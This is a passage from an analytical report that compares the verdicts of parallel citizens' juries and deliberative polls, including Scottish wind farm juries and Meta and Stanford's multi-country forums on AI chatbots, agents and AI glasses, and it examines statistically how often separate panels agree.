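|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.7 → 0.9 | 0.4 → −8.2 | 4.3 → 2.3 |
| Wind farms in the locality (−14 to 14) | 0.1 → −0.7 | −1.3 → −5.9 | 1.4 → −1.4 |
| Wind farm planning (−14 to 14) | 4.4 → 2.9 | 1.4 → −5.7 | 5.3 → 4.4 |

All nine averages fell, so the juries agreed on the direction of the shift. They also agreed on when opinion moved most. Across the three juries together, the largest changes came on the first day, while jurors were hearing and questioning the witnesses. But their final averages differed. On wind power and energy policy, Aberfeldy and Coldstream ended mildly positive and 1.4 points apart, while Helensburgh ended strongly negative, more than nine points below either.

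The Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries began 3.9 points apart on this scale, or 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, a gap that two small samples from the same population sometimes show. They ended 10.5 points apart, or about five standard errors. Allowing for jurors' influence on one another, with the intraclass correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, reduces that to about four, which is still too large for sampling error to explain. Deliberation on the same evidence pushed the two juries much further apart.

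The replaced witnesses are unlikely to explain the differences between the panels. Helensburgh and Aberfeldy had the same five witnesses and finished furthest apart on this scale, while Coldstream, where two of the witnesses were different, finished close to Aberfeldy.

That leaves the town and the people who turned up as possible explanations. A wind farm proposal was under consideration in Helensburgh, and many local people worked at a nearby nuclear submarine base, which may have made nuclear power look like an attractive alternative. However, *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015), the full report on the juries, found that half of the Helensburgh jurors had not heard of the wind farm proposal.

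The Helensburgh jury also had an unusual composition. The recruitment company found that most of the people who failed to attend had expressed moderate support for wind energy. According to Thompson and colleagues, only one juror was consistently positive, and that juror reported feeling like "the only one". Roberts and Escobar add that the jurors scrutinised the evidence unevenly, favouring the case against wind farms. The few absences may therefore have changed what the other jurors heard over the two days.

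The study cannot show how much the town and the mix of jurors each contributed to the verdict, because each town had only one jury. If Helensburgh had held two juries and both had turned against wind power, the town would be the more likely cause. If only one had, the more likely cause would be the mix of jurors.

### The wind farm juries' written principles

Each jury's formal verdict was a list of principles, which the jurors drafted, voted on and ranked. Coldstream produced 12, Helensburgh 14 and Aberfeldy 16. Roberts, Escobar and five colleagues sorted all 42 into nine themes, six of which appeared in all three lists: the energy mix, the impacts of wind farms, the quality of evidence, who should benefit, limits on development and the public's responsibility to use less energy.

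The juries shared six of nine themes, an overlap of 67%. Overlap between pairs of juries ranged from 67% to 88%, with Coldstream and Aberfeldy the most alike. But juries that shared a theme could still disagree about it. On limits, Coldstream and Aberfeldy wanted to restrict the number of turbines in an area, while Helensburgh voted ten to one, with three unsure, that there should be no wind farms. The overlap measure counts these positions as a match because both concern limits.

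The juries also took different positions on the energy mix. Aberfeldy voted 15 to two to phase out traditional energy sources and replace them entirely with renewables, while Coldstream wanted to use every source, including fossil fuels. If agreement requires similar positions as well as a shared subject, all three juries agreed on only two of the nine themes: the need for impartial evidence and the duty to reduce energy use.

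Even on energy use they attached very different weight to the same idea. Coldstream ranked it first, Helensburgh eighth and Aberfeldy twelfth.

Some differences came from how the event was run. Coldstream's jury was the first to try the programme and ran short of time, which partly explains its shorter list. Its principle on fossil fuels replaced an earlier proposal to use only renewables, which ten jurors had supported and five had opposed. Roberts and Escobar think that some jurors changed their minds, but they also report confusion over the voting procedure and growing exhaustion. With a longer afternoon, the same jurors might have adopted the opposite principle.

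Helensburgh's ranked principles show less opposition to wind farms than its survey scores do. The jurors ranked the statement against wind farms joint last and put an independent environmental impact assessment, paid for by energy companies, at the top. Aberfeldy's first principle was also an unbiased assessment of the pros and cons. Comparing only the top principles would suggest that the two juries largely agreed, even though one opposed wind farms and the other broadly accepted them.

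Roberts and Escobar judge that the two more diverse juries reached similar verdicts and that Helensburgh's was somewhat different. That seems right for the principles, though "somewhat" understates the gap in the survey scores.

### Panels that organisers have run in parallel but reported together

Several other projects have put one question to more than one group. ARC-GM's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* describes three online juries on the emergency use of health data, which a health research collaboration in Greater Manchester commissioned in spring 2021. The first jury had 17 members and met over eight afternoons in March, according to its report (ARC-GM, 2021). The third had 18 members and finished on 6 May. All three considered the same data systems, including a national store of Covid-19 data and OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records. The six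 weeks between the first jury and the third matter for a comparison because public events during the pandemic could have changed opinion in that time.

Each of the three juries wrote its own report. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024) then examined the three together in *The power and promise of transparency*, a qualitative study of how the public saw the new uses of data. Such a study is good at finding concerns that recur across juries but less suited to measuring how much the juries differed.

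An earlier project on NHS data partnerships had a similar design. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* describes weekend juries in Taunton, Leeds and London, with 54 participants altogether. Each jury wrote recommendations in its own words, and the research team then combined them into a single summary. A policymaker who reads only the summary learns little about whether the juries disagreed.

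In German planning cells, which Dienel developed alongside Crosby's jury, several groups consider the same question by design. The National Citizens' Technology Forum held panels at six American sites in 2008. With that many groups, researchers can estimate how much verdicts vary between panels much better than they could with two, but only if the organisers keep each group's votes separate. Pooling the votes gives a better estimate of average opinion but discards the information about variation between groups.

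### Broad agreement and disagreement on details

The table brings together the three comparisons with separate results.

| Question | Panels | Held constant | Agreement on the main question | Agreement on details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of patient records (Tully and colleagues) | 2 juries of 17 | Area, pool of applicants, witnesses, programme | Yes: 17 to 0 and 13 to 4 in favour | Same majority on 5 of 7 users, with no reversals in their order |
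| Accuracy or explanation in AI decisions (van der Veer and colleagues) | 2 juries of 18 | Witnesses, scenarios, programme | Yes in health care | No on job applicants: a three-way tie and a 14-vote majority |
| Principles for wind farms (Thompson and colleagues; Roberts and Escobar) | 3 juries of 14 to 18 | Facilitators, programme, most witnesses | No: two mildly positive on wind power, one strongly negative | 6 of 9 themes shared, but similar positions on only 2 |

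Panels sometimes agree on the broad direction and differ over conditions and strength. Both patient records juries wanted the records and an opt-out, but they differed in the size of their majorities and over a few of the organisations that should get access. The two AI panels followed the same pattern on health care. The wind farm juries did not, because Helensburgh disagreed with the others about whether wind power is a good thing, though it shared some of their detailed demands about evidence.

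Another possible explanation, which needs no difference between broad and detailed questions, is that small panels tend to agree with each other when opinion is lopsided and disagree when it is close. In the patient records pair, the juries disagreed on local authorities and the private company, the two questions on which the 34 jurors were most evenly divided, with 47% in favour each time. If both juries had come from a public with the same levels of support as the 34 jurors, they would have had the same majority on just under six of the seven questions, on average, compared with the five on which they actually did.

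Broad questions often get lopsided answers, since few people oppose medical research in principle but many disagree about the conditions. That alone would make panels seem to agree on direction and differ on detail. But the juries also agreed on one detail, whether insurers should see patient records, which only three members of jury 1 and one of jury 2 supported. In the AI pair, the juries agreed where at least 86% of jurors chose the same system, and split where the most popular system had 56%.

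On this evidence, the one-sidedness of informed opinion predicts agreement better than the breadth of the question, which matters mainly because it affects how one-sided opinion is. Neither explains the result in Helensburgh, where the jury moved so far from the others that closely divided opinion and small numbers are not enough to account for the difference. Something about the town or the people in the room must also have had an effect.

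### How typical these comparisons are

Three sets of juries are too few to estimate how often panels agree, and these three were not randomly selected. The two pairs are also not fully independent of each other. Both used facilitators from the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that Crosby founded, both recruited most of their jurors through a jobs website, and several researchers worked on both. Many of the same people also worked on the pandemic juries. If this team is unusually good at running juries consistently, its pairs will agree more than pairs run by others.

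Both pairs also matched jurors on their prior views, which many panels leave to chance. Matching should bring verdicts closer together if people's starting opinions affect their final ones. The wind farm organisers also tried to recruit people with a range of attitudes, but absences can quickly undo this, as they did in Helensburgh.

The wind farm juries were all held for research, and no planning decision depended on them. An official jury deciding on a real wind farm might face campaigns and press coverage that vary from place to place, and a second jury would have to sit after the first verdict was public.

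Selective reporting could also bias the record. A commissioner who pays for two juries and gets opposite answers may find the disagreement awkward to report and combine the results or explain one away instead. How often this happens is unknown. Researchers do sometimes publish a clear disagreement, as in the Scottish study. But its organisers chose the three towns because their experience of wind farms differed, which probably made disagreement more likely than among three ordinary towns.

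## Did the four countries in Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots reach the same verdicts?

Small juries often disagree by chance, so a fairer test needs larger panels. In October 2023 Meta ran deliberative polls on the same set of proposals about AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 336 to 414 participants in each country.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the results by country in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. They advise readers to treat the forum as "four independent deliberations", because the polling firm YouGov recruited each sample separately. Fishkin calls them "four national experiments" in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

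Each country's panel came from a different public, so the four are not strictly parallel, and any disagreement could reflect national differences as well as recruitment or chance. Agreement is easier to interpret, because two panels from the same country have more in common than a German panel and a Brazilian one, and would probably agree at least as often.

### Four samples and one agenda

YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in online panels, and 5,476 of them said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those interested and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Goyal and colleagues report that the assignment was random.

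| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 |
| Deliberated | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Turnout among those invited | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Controls who answered both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 |
| Average age of deliberators | 38.7 | 51.6 | 46.3 | 47.0 |

In all, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 served as controls. (Some tables in the report give slightly different counts, such as 399 for Germany.)

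Over one weekend, participants discussed the proposals in 166 groups of about ten, each in its own country's language. The groups in each country chose their own questions for the experts, so the experts may have covered different topics in different countries.

The discussions ran on Stanford's online platform, where software replaces the human moderator. This removes differences in facilitators' manner, which are one source of variation between juries. Replacing the moderator also seems to have little effect on the size or direction of opinion change. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinion shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

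The samples differed more. Over half of the German deliberators were older than 54, compared with 19% of the Brazilians. Age affected opinion strongly in some places. Before deliberating, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more likely than older Americans to support several proposals on romantic and other unrestricted uses of chatbots. YouGov weighted each sample to match its country's adult population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. This helps, but it cannot correct for an interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, probably a higher share than in the wider public at the time. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first interviewed went on to deliberate, so the claim by Chang and colleagues that the results generalise to each country's population depends heavily on the weights.

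### The same majority on 28 of 36 proposals

The report gives each sample's support for 36 proposals before and after deliberation. For 26 of them, its tables divide answers on the 0 to 10 scale into opposed, in the middle, in favour and "do not know". For the other ten, on the sources and perspectives that chatbots should draw on, the tables give only the share who approved. We calculated the counts and averages in the rest of this section from those tables, except where we attribute a figure to someone else.

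We counted a majority when more than 50% of a sample was in favour. The denominator includes people who answered "do not know" or gave a middle answer.

All four countries were on the same side of 50% on 24 of the 36 proposals before deliberation and on 28 afterwards. Of those 28, 21 had majority support in every country and seven had it in none. For example, between 78% and 88% of each sample wanted chatbots to use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history. Between 15% and 24% would let developers make chatbots as human-like as possible without telling the user.

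The table compares the countries in pairs. The last column gives the average gap between the two countries' levels of support after deliberation.

| Pair | Same majority before (of 36) | Same majority after (of 36) | Average gap in support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Germany | 27 | 34 | 8.8 points |
| Brazil and Spain | 28 | 30 | 6.7 points |
| Brazil and United States | 26 | 31 | 6.9 points |
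| Germany and Spain | 31 | 30 | 6.1 points |
| Germany and United States | 33 | 33 | 7.2 points |
| Spain and United States | 32 | 31 | 6.0 points |

The two measures give almost opposite results. Majorities in Brazil and Germany agreed on more proposals than those in any other pair of countries, yet their levels of support were furthest apart. Many of the large gaps were on proposals that majorities in both countries supported. For instance, 83% of Brazilians and 58% of Germans would let chatbots use data on online activity with the user's permission. Spain and the United States had the closest levels of support, but their majorities disagreed on five proposals, including several on which opinion was almost evenly divided.

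For comparison, we estimated how often a second panel from the same country would have agreed with the first, for every country and proposal, allowing for sampling error in both panels and for the design effect of 1.45 assumed earlier. On average, two panels from one country should reach the same majority on about 34 of the 36 proposals, while pairs of different countries did so on 31.5. Sampling error alone would therefore account for about half of the disagreements between countries. The estimate of 34 is optimistic because it leaves out anything that affects a whole panel, such as a persuasive expert.

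The 36 proposals come in sets, such as three on past conversations and four on offensive content, so they are not 36 independent tests.

Other definitions of agreement change the totals:

- If we exclude the people who answered "do not know" from the 26 scale items, the number of proposals with the same majority in all four countries rises from 26 to 30 instead of from 24 to 28.
- If we ask only whether more people were in favour than opposed, which is possible for the 26 scale items, all four countries agreed on 22 before deliberation and 24 after.
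- If a proposal needed 70% support to pass, the four countries would have agreed on 25 of the 36 after deliberation, passing four everywhere and rejecting 21.

### The eight proposals that divided the countries

Eight proposals ended with a majority in some countries and not in others. To separate near-ties from real disagreements, we treated a split as clear if support was more than six points above 50% in one country and more than six points below 50% in another. Six points is roughly the 95% margin of error for one of these samples, including the design effect.

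| Proposal (percentage in favour after deliberation) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear split** | | | | |
| Use data such as online activity to personalise chats | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Let users interact in any legal way, informed or not | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 |
| **Large gap, but only one side clear of 50%** | | | | |
| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 77.4 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 |
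| Design chatbots to be human-like | 48.2 | 39.6 | 53.7 | 43.4 |
| **Near-tie** | | | | |
| Prefer edgy responses in chatbots meant for amusement | 49.3 | 47.7 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| Let entertaining characters give responses some find offensive | 45.7 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Let any chatbot give such responses if users are informed | 49.7 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Keep entertaining chatbots from answering outside their role | 47.9 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 58.3 |

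Only two of the eight meet the test for a clear split. On the first, about online activity, support was twice as high in Brazil as in Germany. The countries disagreed about what a chatbot should do by default, since majorities in all four were in favor once the words "with the permission of the user" were added. On the second, Brazilians were much more willing than Americans to let users do anything the law allows.

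The human-like and country-of-origin proposals are harder to classify. Support differed between countries by 14 and 30 points respectively, far more than chance would produce. But a second Spanish sample could easily have landed on the other side of 50% on either proposal, and all four countries would then have reached the same verdict on it despite large differences in support.

Some splits would have occurred even if the four publics had been identical. If support for each proposal in every country had equalled the average of the four samples, chance would have split the countries on about five proposals, compared with the eight that actually split. Majority agreement had the same weakness in the small juries, and samples of 400 reduce it but don't remove it.

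The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped design and run the forum, analysed a sample of the discussions and reports that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. The survey does not show stronger opposition in those two countries. After deliberation, 37% or 38% of participants in every country would let informed users have such relationships, and opposition was highest in Germany (50.5%), compared with 47.4% in Spain and 45.7% in Brazil.

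BIT also describes Brazil as an outlier that saw local perspectives as critical. The survey partly supports this, as 69% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to use sources from the user's national organisations, the highest share of the four countries. But Brazil also had the lowest support, at 62%, for chatbots citing local media and national guidance even when these conflict with the chatbot maker's values. BIT's account and the survey thus show different disagreements between the countries, so comparisons that rely on a summary of what panels said may mislead.

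### Did the countries move closer together?

On a typical proposal, the gap between the most and least supportive country shrank from 14.6 points before deliberation to 12.5 after. It narrowed on 23 proposals, widened on 12 and stayed the same on one. Four samples of this size from a single public would differ by only five or six points on average, so most of the remaining gap reflects real differences between the countries. After deliberation, the gap was more than 11 points on 17 of the 36 proposals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

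Nearly all the narrowing came from Brazil. Among Germany, Spain and the United States, the average gap was 9.8 points before deliberation and 9.6 after. Brazil began as the most favourable country on many proposals and moved towards the others. For example, Brazilian support for using international organisations' perspectives, even against local or national ones, fell from 70% to 62%, while Spanish support rose from 47% to 55%. In the pairwise table, the two countries' majorities agreed on more proposals after deliberation in every pair that included Brazil and in no other pair.

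Percentages can mislead here because so many people stopped answering "do not know". Average ratings on the 0 to 10 scale avoid that problem and give a similar result. The gap between the highest and lowest country fell from 1.14 to 0.99 points on average.

The report gives control-group ratings for 35 of the 36 proposals, all except the general one on human-like design. On those 35, the gap between the four countries' control groups was 0.89 at the first survey and 0.94 at the second, while the gap between their deliberators fell from 1.15 to 0.99. The deliberators therefore started further apart than the control groups and ended about as far apart as the control groups were. Deliberation may have drawn the countries together, or it may have removed differences caused only by who turned up. Sample size does not explain why the control groups started closer together, because their samples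 were mostly smaller and should have differed more by chance.

Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that views often moved "toward consensus" and changed by as much as 20.5%. The consensus claim is only partly true of the countries, because the gap between them widened on a third of the proposals. The 20.5 figure matches a gain in knowledge, the rise in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The largest change in support for any of the 36 proposals was 16 points.

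### Shared and opposing shifts

The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

| Thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

All four countries shifted in the same direction, three of them by almost the same amount. But the gap between Brazil and the United States barely changed, from 28 points before deliberation to 27 after. Comparing shifts therefore suggests close agreement, while comparing levels suggests a large disagreement. The report has no control figures for this question, so some of the rise might have happened without deliberation.

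The sharpest contrast between the countries was over making chatbots human-like. In Spain, support rose from 37.7% before deliberation to 53.7% after. In Germany it fell from 41.9% to 39.6%, while opposition rose from 37.0% to 45.4%. Support barely changed in Brazil (up 0.7 points) and rose by 4 points in the United States. Spain went from the least supportive of the four countries to the most supportive.

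Support moved in the same direction in all four countries on 15 of the 36 proposals, rising on 13 and falling on two. If each country had moved up or down at random, we would expect only four or five such matches. But this comparison exaggerates the agreement, because support tends to rise when undecided people form an opinion, even if opinion has not become more favourable. On whether entertaining chatbots should stay within their role, for example, German support rose by 7.7 points, but opposition rose by 7.0, the share who did not know fell by 10.0 and the average rating hardly moved. By average rating, all four countries moved the same way on 13 proposals.

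The countries agreed more when only their top choices are compared. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the most popular of the 36 proposals was letting chatbots use past conversations if users know and can delete their history. In Germany it came third, behind two proposals on citing reliable sources. Making chatbots as human-like as possible without informing the user came last in three countries and second to last in Spain, by a tenth of a point.

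One further question asked participants to choose how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot.

| Preferred option after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every response | 27% | 12% | 6% | 19% |
| Periodically | 22% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| When the user first registers | 43% | 49% | 45% | 39% |
| Never | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

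All four samples ended with the same top option, though none gave it a majority. The Americans had begun with a slight preference for disclosure with every response. In Spain and the United States, the top option led by about two points, less than half the standard error of that lead, so a repeat could easily have put periodic disclosure first. A repeat would be unlikely to favour never disclosing, which had 5% or less everywhere. A company that needed one rule could treat the four verdicts as agreeing, but the Brazilian and Spanish samples differed in how strongly they objected to repeated reminders.

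### How much opinion moved without deliberation

Ratings changed even in the control groups, which did not deliberate. Ignoring direction, the average rating on the 35 proposals with figures for both groups moved by 0.31 points among people who had spent a weekend on the subject. Among controls it moved by 0.17 points, a little over half as much.

To isolate the effect of the event, Chang and colleagues subtract one change from the other:

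difference-in-differences = (deliberators after − before) − (controls after − before)

Among Americans who deliberated, the rating for chatbots using past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15. It fell by 0.37 among American controls. The event itself might explain the difference-in-differences of about −0.60.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
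|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift among deliberators (0 to 10 scale) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Average shift among controls | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Significant difference-in-differences (of 36) | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Significant gap between the two groups at the start (of 36) | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows are counts by Chang and colleagues. Their 36 items are almost the same as ours, but they include the question on disclosure and leave out the general one on human-like design.

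Deliberation changed opinion, but mostly on different items in different countries. Of the 144 comparisons (36 items in each of four countries), 30 were significant at the 5% level, against about seven expected by chance. No item showed a significant effect in all four countries, and two showed significant effects in three. In those three countries, deliberation lowered support for using past conversations without telling the user, and raised support for using them if users know and can delete their history. In Germany, opinion moved in the same direction on both items, but the effects were not significant.

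On two other items, deliberation had significant effects in opposite directions in different countries. Relative to controls, it raised ratings of international perspectives by 0.49 points in Spain and lowered them by 0.55 in Brazil. On using chatbots to help with human relationships without the other person's knowledge, the effect was −0.73 points in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany. The German effect was positive because deliberators' ratings fell only slightly, while the controls' fell by 0.57 points.

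The German figures also need particular care because German deliberators and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items at the first survey, when about two would be expected by chance. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, but only 40% of the Germans invited to deliberate took part, while 81% of the German controls answered the second survey. The deliberators were probably not typical of those invited. On letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, German deliberators rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while controls began at 4.83 and barely moved. This counts as a significant effect of deliberation, but some of the rise may be an unusual group moving back towards the average on a second survey.

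Hewitt and colleagues took the chatbot part of their standard for judging language models from the United States sample, which had the fewest significant effects. If they had used the Spanish sample, the standard would have included a 16-point rise in support for human-like chatbots instead of a 4-point rise.

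## Do the results hold in later years and in other countries?

The four 2023 panels met in the same month and discussed the same agenda. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have also run forums in other years, so we can check whether panels reach similar verdicts when the date, subject and countries change.

| Forum | Countries | Deliberators | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 | more than 6,300 | Bullying in virtual reality |
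| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 580 | AI glasses and other wearables |
| November 2025 (industry-wide) | India, United States | 503 | AI agents |

No forum repeated another's agenda in full, so the comparison is limited to a handful of similar proposals, one question about attitudes to AI that the organisers kept asking, and the American and Indian panels on AI glasses, which considered the same list of proposals.

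### Thirty-two countries, one set of figures

The 2022 forum asked what companies should do about bullying in the metaverse, the shared worlds people enter through virtual-reality headsets. The hardest questions concerned members-only spaces, where users may expect privacy. According to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, 14 polling organisations recruited people from nine regions to discuss 56 proposals in 23 languages.

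Sources give different numbers of participants. Before the event, Meta expected nearly 6,000 (*Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, 2022). It later gave both 6,488 and 6,000 on the same page. Stanford's "more than 6,300" is the safest figure, because its lab directed the deliberations and published the results.

| Proposal for members-only spaces (most apply where bullying is repeated) | Before | After |
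|---|---|---|
| Notify users of the bullying when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Require creators to take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
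| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

These percentages combine all nine regions, so they show where a split was likely but not directly how far the regions agreed. If support for stopping invitations was exactly 49% in every region and each panel had 700 participants, the chance that all nine panels would end below 50% is only about 3%, using the design effect of 1.45 assumed earlier. On video capture, by contrast, a region would have had to fall 21 points below the world average to end without a majority. On a typical proposal in 2023, only 12.5 points separated the most and least supportive countries, so the regions probably agreed on the milder measures and split on some of the harsher ones.

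The shifts are harder to break down by region. Support rose on all nine proposals, by 4 to 12 points, and average ratings also rose on the two proposals for which Stanford's announcement reports them. But these combined figures could hide a fall in some regions. For example, if support for video capture had risen by 14 points in eight regions of equal size and fallen by 4 in the ninth, the combined rise would still be 12. The announcement also does not compare these rises with changes in the control group.

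### Similar proposals, different years

The topic changed from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, in the 2024 forum. Chang and colleagues again treat each country as a separate deliberation. This time there were five countries, with 1,033 people in the control groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the 2025 industry-wide forum, which Stanford ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

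Several of the 2023 verdicts recurred in 2024. All four 2023 panels strongly supported letting chatbots use past conversations if the user knows about it. The 2024 panels also supported agents that remember, especially with transparency and user controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they wanted users to actively choose whether agents remember, rather than have memory switched on by default or be asked only once.

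The result that repeated most closely concerns culture. Participants in 2024 preferred agents tailored to their region or culture over standardised ones, and so did both the Indian and the American participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. The 2025 panels added the condition that agents should ask users about their norms instead of inferring them from location or language.

The results on human-like design are less clear. Broxmeyer wrote that a majority in 2023 accepted human-like chatbots as long as people were informed, but the general proposal, without that condition, won a majority only in Spain. In 2024 participants favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and wanted to know when an agent was detecting those cues. Whether the two years agree depends on which 2023 proposal is compared with the 2024 result.

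All these summaries describe the later verdicts in words, without percentages, so "supported" could mean 55% or 85%. The 2024 panels were also small, averaging about 177 people per country. With the same design effect, a panel of that size has a 95% margin of error of about nine points.

### AI glasses in the United States and India

In the forum on wearables, an American and an Indian panel both considered 27 proposals about glasses with a camera and an AI assistant, so we can count how often they agreed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's American report covers 319 people and its Indian report (2026) covers 261, while Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives the figures as 300 and 250.

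Majorities in the United States and India took the same side on 13 of the 27 proposals before deliberation and on 18 afterwards. Participants in both countries strongly preferred that users control what the glasses capture (85.5% in the United States, 81.2% in India) and wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. But support after deliberation differed by an average of 20 points between the two countries, compared with 6 to 9 points between any two of the 2023 countries.

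| Who should decide how people use AI glasses in public? | United States, before → after | India, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 59.2% → 67.9% | 73.3% → 71.4% |
| Governments | 31.6% → 38.9% | 64.9% → 74.1% |
| Companies | 22.7% → 23.9% | 57.6% → 53.3% |
| The AI assistant | 21.5% → 19.6% | 62.4% → 50.0% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 35.8% → 24.3% | 42.2% → 37.0% |

Before deliberation, majorities of the Indian panel supported each of four different deciders. They may have wanted several bodies to have a say, but they may also have tended to agree with whatever the survey proposed. About half the Indian participants (50.9%) agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, compared with 20% of the Americans. This may reflect the same tendency to agree, or the Indian participants may have experienced the software differently. Either way,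 differences in levels of agreement between the two countries don't purely reflect different opinions about glasses.

The Indian sample is also unusual. Only 17.6% of it was rural, in a country where most people live in villages, and about 45% were graduates. These figures make it hard to accept Stanford's claim that the sample is representative of the general population.

Average ratings changed significantly in both countries on five of the 27 proposals, and fell in every case. These were the two versions of letting glasses record without the user's involvement and three of the four proposals to have no rules. On no proposal did ratings move significantly in opposite directions. Counting changes of any size, ratings moved the same way on 18 of the 27, compared with the 13 or 14 expected by chance.

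### One question asked in three years

In each forum on AI, the organisers asked participants whether AI has positive impacts on their lives. The measure combines three questions, on everyday life, work and personal life. The table shows the results for 2024 and 2025 and repeats only the American result from the four in 2023.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
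| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose in all 11 samples. South Africa's rise of 1.1 points is too small to distinguish from no change, but if each panel were equally likely to move up or down, all 11 would rise about once in 2,000 tries.

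These were not 11 independent tests, though, because the same organisers ran every event on the same platform. A weekend spent learning about AI at a forum set up by a company that sells it could make people in any country friendlier to the technology. Neither of the 2025 reports compares the rise with a control group.

### Why the American figure fell

After deliberation, 54.4% of the American panel saw positive impacts in 2023 and 47.2% in 2025. Stanford's American report describes this as a drop of 9.7 percentage points, but the two figures differ by 7.2 points.

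A drop of 7.2 points could be chance, because two American panels of these sizes could differ by up to about nine points even if public opinion had not changed. But before deliberating, the 2025 panel was 11.6 points below the 2023 one, a gap of about three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Participants gave these answers before the 2025 discussions began, so the discussions cannot have lowered them. The topic could have affected the answers only if an invitation to discuss one AI product attracts different people from an invitation to discuss another.

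Americans may have become warier of AI over the two years. Opinion in India shows no similar fall, since it started 6.4 points higher in 2025 than in 2024 and ended within a point of the 2024 result. The sample may also have changed, though not obviously, since the average age of the American deliberators was 47.0 in 2023 and 48.5 in 2025. The wording of the question may have differed too. Stanford prints it with the phrase "(generative) AI", and the brackets suggest that some of the surveys included the word "generative" and others left it out. People who dislike chatbots might answer differently about AI in general.

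The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Control groups that had answered the question in both years would help, because a similar fall among them would rule out chance differences in who attended the panels as the cause.

### Two American panels in the same month

The American report also gives conflicting sources for the 47.2%. The text cites the industry-wide forum on AI agents, but the list of sources above the table cites the forum on wearables. If the text is right, the figure comes from a different panel, which had discussed a different subject.

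The two events seem to have had separate panels. Meta lists them as separate forums with different guiding questions. Their participant totals were 503 and 550, so the panels were not identical, but a few people could have attended both.

If both American panels answered the question about positive impacts, the organisers have two samples of the same public answering the same question in the same month on the same platform, which is rare. A difference between them could not be explained by date. Stanford's and Meta's accounts of the industry-wide forum give its conclusions without percentages, and the American report gives only one figure for 2025, so only the panels' themes can be compared. On these the panels agree. Participants in the industry-wide forum were more open to agents handling medical or financial tasks if the user had to approve the final action, and the wearables panel wanted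 glasses to capture only what the user directs.

Publishing the second figure would be easy and would test the American fall directly. If about half of the 503 were American, chance alone could produce a gap of up to ten points between the two panels. If the panels differed by seven points within one month, a seven-point fall over two years would look unremarkable.

### World Wide Views

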